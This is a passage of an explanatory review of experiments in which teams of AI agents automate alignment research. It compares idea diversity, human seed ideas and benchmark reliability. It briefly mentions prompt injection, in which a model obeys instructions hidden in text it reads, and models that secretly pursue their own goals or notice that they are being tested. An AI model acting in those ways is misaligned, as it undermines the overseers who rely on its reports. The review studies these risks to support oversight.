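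Chen and colleagues report that the breadth of the agents' ideas did not correlate with performance. Over a typical run, idea entropy stayed roughly flat, falling slightly, while the best score so far kept rising. But the best score so far can never fall, so these trends can't show that variety is useless. The average run had about 80% of its final score after a quarter of its attempts, when the search was still fairly varied. Early variety may have helped, or the easy improvements may just come first in any search.

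A better test is to change how varied the ideas are. In two further runs, agents could train a method only if another model judged it surprising enough, though they could resubmit as often as they liked. The best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking.

An automated audit, which tests the trained model in simulated conversations, gave the reverse ranking. The novel method made the model much safer on power seeking. On sycophancy, it did worse than the usual method and barely better than no training. The usual search had therefore missed some good methods, but unusual methods were not better in general. There was only one run for each failure, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

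### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could provide useful starting points. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. In 30 runs, agents began with one of these ideas, and they performed about as well as agents that chose their own direction in 30 other runs.

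The test of variety used jailbreaks, for which researchers had proposed seven ideas. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea shared by all five agents, and seven had a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas did no better than the others, though they should have done best if the April result applied here. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

The variety did not last either. Teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits and teams that shared one idea began with 1.5, but the difference vanished within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. Chen and colleagues calculated entropy from the eleven methods around each point in a run. Ten methods from one family and one from another give an entropy of 0.44 bits, so teams near 0.4 were working almost entirely on one kind of method.

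The human ideas also served as a benchmark for the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, at $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

This comparison doesn't show that agents have better ideas than people. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them, while the agents learned from more than a hundred attempts on most failures. On three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero, sometimes because the idea damaged the model's other abilities, so any acceptable method with a positive score would have beaten the human ideas.

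The agents also tried far more methods, between 44 and 221 on each of these failures, while people proposed between one and seven. If human and automated ideas were equally good, so that each had the same chance of being the best, the agents would still have won on all seven failures about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than the 28 they recruited.

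In both experiments, the agents' main strength was that they could make many attempts with little effort. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. When a problem has a score, a team loses little by trying bad ideas and discarding them.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Different starting points kept a team varied and raised its score in April, but neither effect lasted in August. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this.

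| | April | August (jailbreaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Vague directions | Detailed human ideas |
| Team | Nine copies of Opus 4.6 | Five copies of Opus 4.8 |
| Shared survey of the literature | No | Yes |
| Teams for each arrangement | One | Seven |
| Extra variety | Lasted | Gone after about 20 methods |
| Score | Higher | No better |

The kind of starting point is one likely cause. A direction such as "use interpretability tools" leaves an agent room to keep finding new ideas. A detailed proposal can fail, and the August instructions let agents abandon it after a fair try. They may well then turn to whatever leads the leaderboard. This would fit the April team's poor experience with detailed ideas, although Claude wrote those ideas.

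The problems also differ. Jailbreaks have a large literature and well-known remedies, so there may have been less left to discover. Training a strong model with a weak one was a more open problem, and the best of the four existing methods that people had tuned recovered less than a quarter of the gap. The 30-minute limit in August further narrowed the choice of methods. Only two of the 1,601 used reinforcement learning, because it takes longer.

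Chance may matter as much as any of these. The August comparison used seven teams of each kind, and the April one used a single pair. Chen and colleagues saw large differences between identical runs. If Wen and colleagues' teams varied as much, repeating the comparison a few times could have shrunk or removed the benefit of assigned directions. The August result is the more reliable of the two, but it covers only one failure and one small model.

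### Forum, model or literature

Neither experiment shows why agents converge. The cause could be that they read each other's results on the forum, that they are copies of one model, or that they know the same published research. Each cause would need a different remedy, and cutting links between agents would help only if the forum is making them converge.

The pool of ideas from April suggests that the model matters. Claude filled the pool with self-training ideas before any agent had posted a result, so the forum can't have caused that bias. People who ask one model for research ideas face the same problem.

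The literature seems to affect which methods the agents choose. The August agents were all copies of Opus 4.8, yet they favoured different methods for different failures, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the dominant publications on each failure. But the model was trained on much of the same literature, so removing the survey would not remove that influence. Some methods may also suit some failures better.

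The forum can plausibly add to convergence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the April set-up with two agents and found that one agent's persuasion made the other 21 percentage points more likely to change its research direction. In the jailbreak runs, variety fell from 1.9 bits to 0.4 while agents were reading the leaderboard. The agents might have converged without the leaderboard, though, if each had found in its own trials that the same method worked best.

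An experiment could separate the three causes by varying them independently. Each team would either have a forum or not, consist of one model or several, and read a common survey or different parts of the literature. Running seven teams in each of the eight arrangements would take 56 teams. At the August rate, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, so the experiment would cost roughly $54,000 plus the GPUs.

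The teams' first proposals would be especially informative, because agents write them before anyone has posted a result. If those proposals are already alike, the forum can't have caused the similarity, but if they start out varied and converge only in teams with a forum, the forum probably caused the convergence.

### When the score is wrong or missing

Both experiments depended on a score, and if the score is a poor measure, a whole team can be misled at once. Chen and colleagues had one team work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is reading. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% on a second benchmark and −12% on a third, where it made the model slightly worse. Separating the agents would not have helped, because they would all have used the same benchmark.

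Bowkis and colleagues address the fuzzy questions, which have no such score. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that the assessment could look convincing and still be badly wrong, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

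Individual findings could be mistaken, or sound findings could all rest on one uncertain assumption, as in Bowkis and colleagues' example of the ten papers. They expect automation to make both problems worse. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model also share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same errors.

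Reviewers can't always find such shared errors by comparing papers in pairs. Suppose papers A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and paper C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the papers then look independent, because knowing that one is wrong doesn't help a reader predict whether another is. But the chance that all three are wrong is one in four, instead of the one in eight it would be if all three were independent.

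Assigning directions would solve only part of this problem. Nine agents could study a model's honesty by nine methods and still make the same mistake about what the results mean. Somebody must also choose the directions. Bowkis and colleagues consider this choice hard to supervise because it requires judging which lines of research are worthwhile and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. In April, the researchers did not need to choose well because they could soon see from the PGR which directions were working.

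### How much of alignment can have a score

Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), written before Bowkis and colleagues' paper, is more hopeful about large parts of the field. Carlsmith argued that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though he agreed that some other alignment research might be unusually hard to judge. The comparison with normal science is weaker if, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, alignment researchers can't correct their mistakes in time.

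Even a scored experiment involves judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read the results. Chen and colleagues seem to have moved towards this view. In August they contrasted a fallible human with "an objective benchmark", but their revised paper refers only to benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance.

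Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He expects AI agents to become good at designing and running alignment experiments, because the same skills serve research on making AI more capable. But he groups benchmark design with conceptual research, which involves working out what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. On this view, Anthropic's agents automated the easiest part of the job to automate, after people had done the conceptual part.

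*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, makes a practical case for extending that part. frmsaul proposes building more benchmarks for safety research and giving AI as many "number-go-up" tasks as possible, meaning those with a number that anyone can check. People could then spend their time deciding what to measure. frmsaul concedes that some questions don't fit this approach, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

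Some evidence suggests that people still matter at that stage. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct AI agents that create benchmarks and found human input pivotal, particularly in generating ideas. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from human ideas, but their agents already had benchmarks to work with. Both results would make sense if human guidance matters mainly before a team has something reliable to measure. If so, variety among the people who design benchmarks may matter more than variety among the agents that work on them.

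Anthropic hopes that progress on scored problems will eventually help with unscored ones. If agents found a way to train strong models with weak supervision that worked in every domain, researchers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier work. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone would have to be able to judge performance on a fuzzy task to know that such training had carried over to it. In the April results, the second-best method succeeded on mathematics but failed on code, and the researchers could tell only because they had correct answers for both.

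Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to study fuzzy questions despite this. Experimenters could choose problems that experts have recently solved, and use agents whose training ended before the solutions appeared. Teams of non-experts, with different structures and review methods, would work on the problems with the agents' help. The teams would have no score to guide them, but the experimenters would know the answers. Comparing linked and separate teams would show whether sharing results still helps when nobody on the team can check them.
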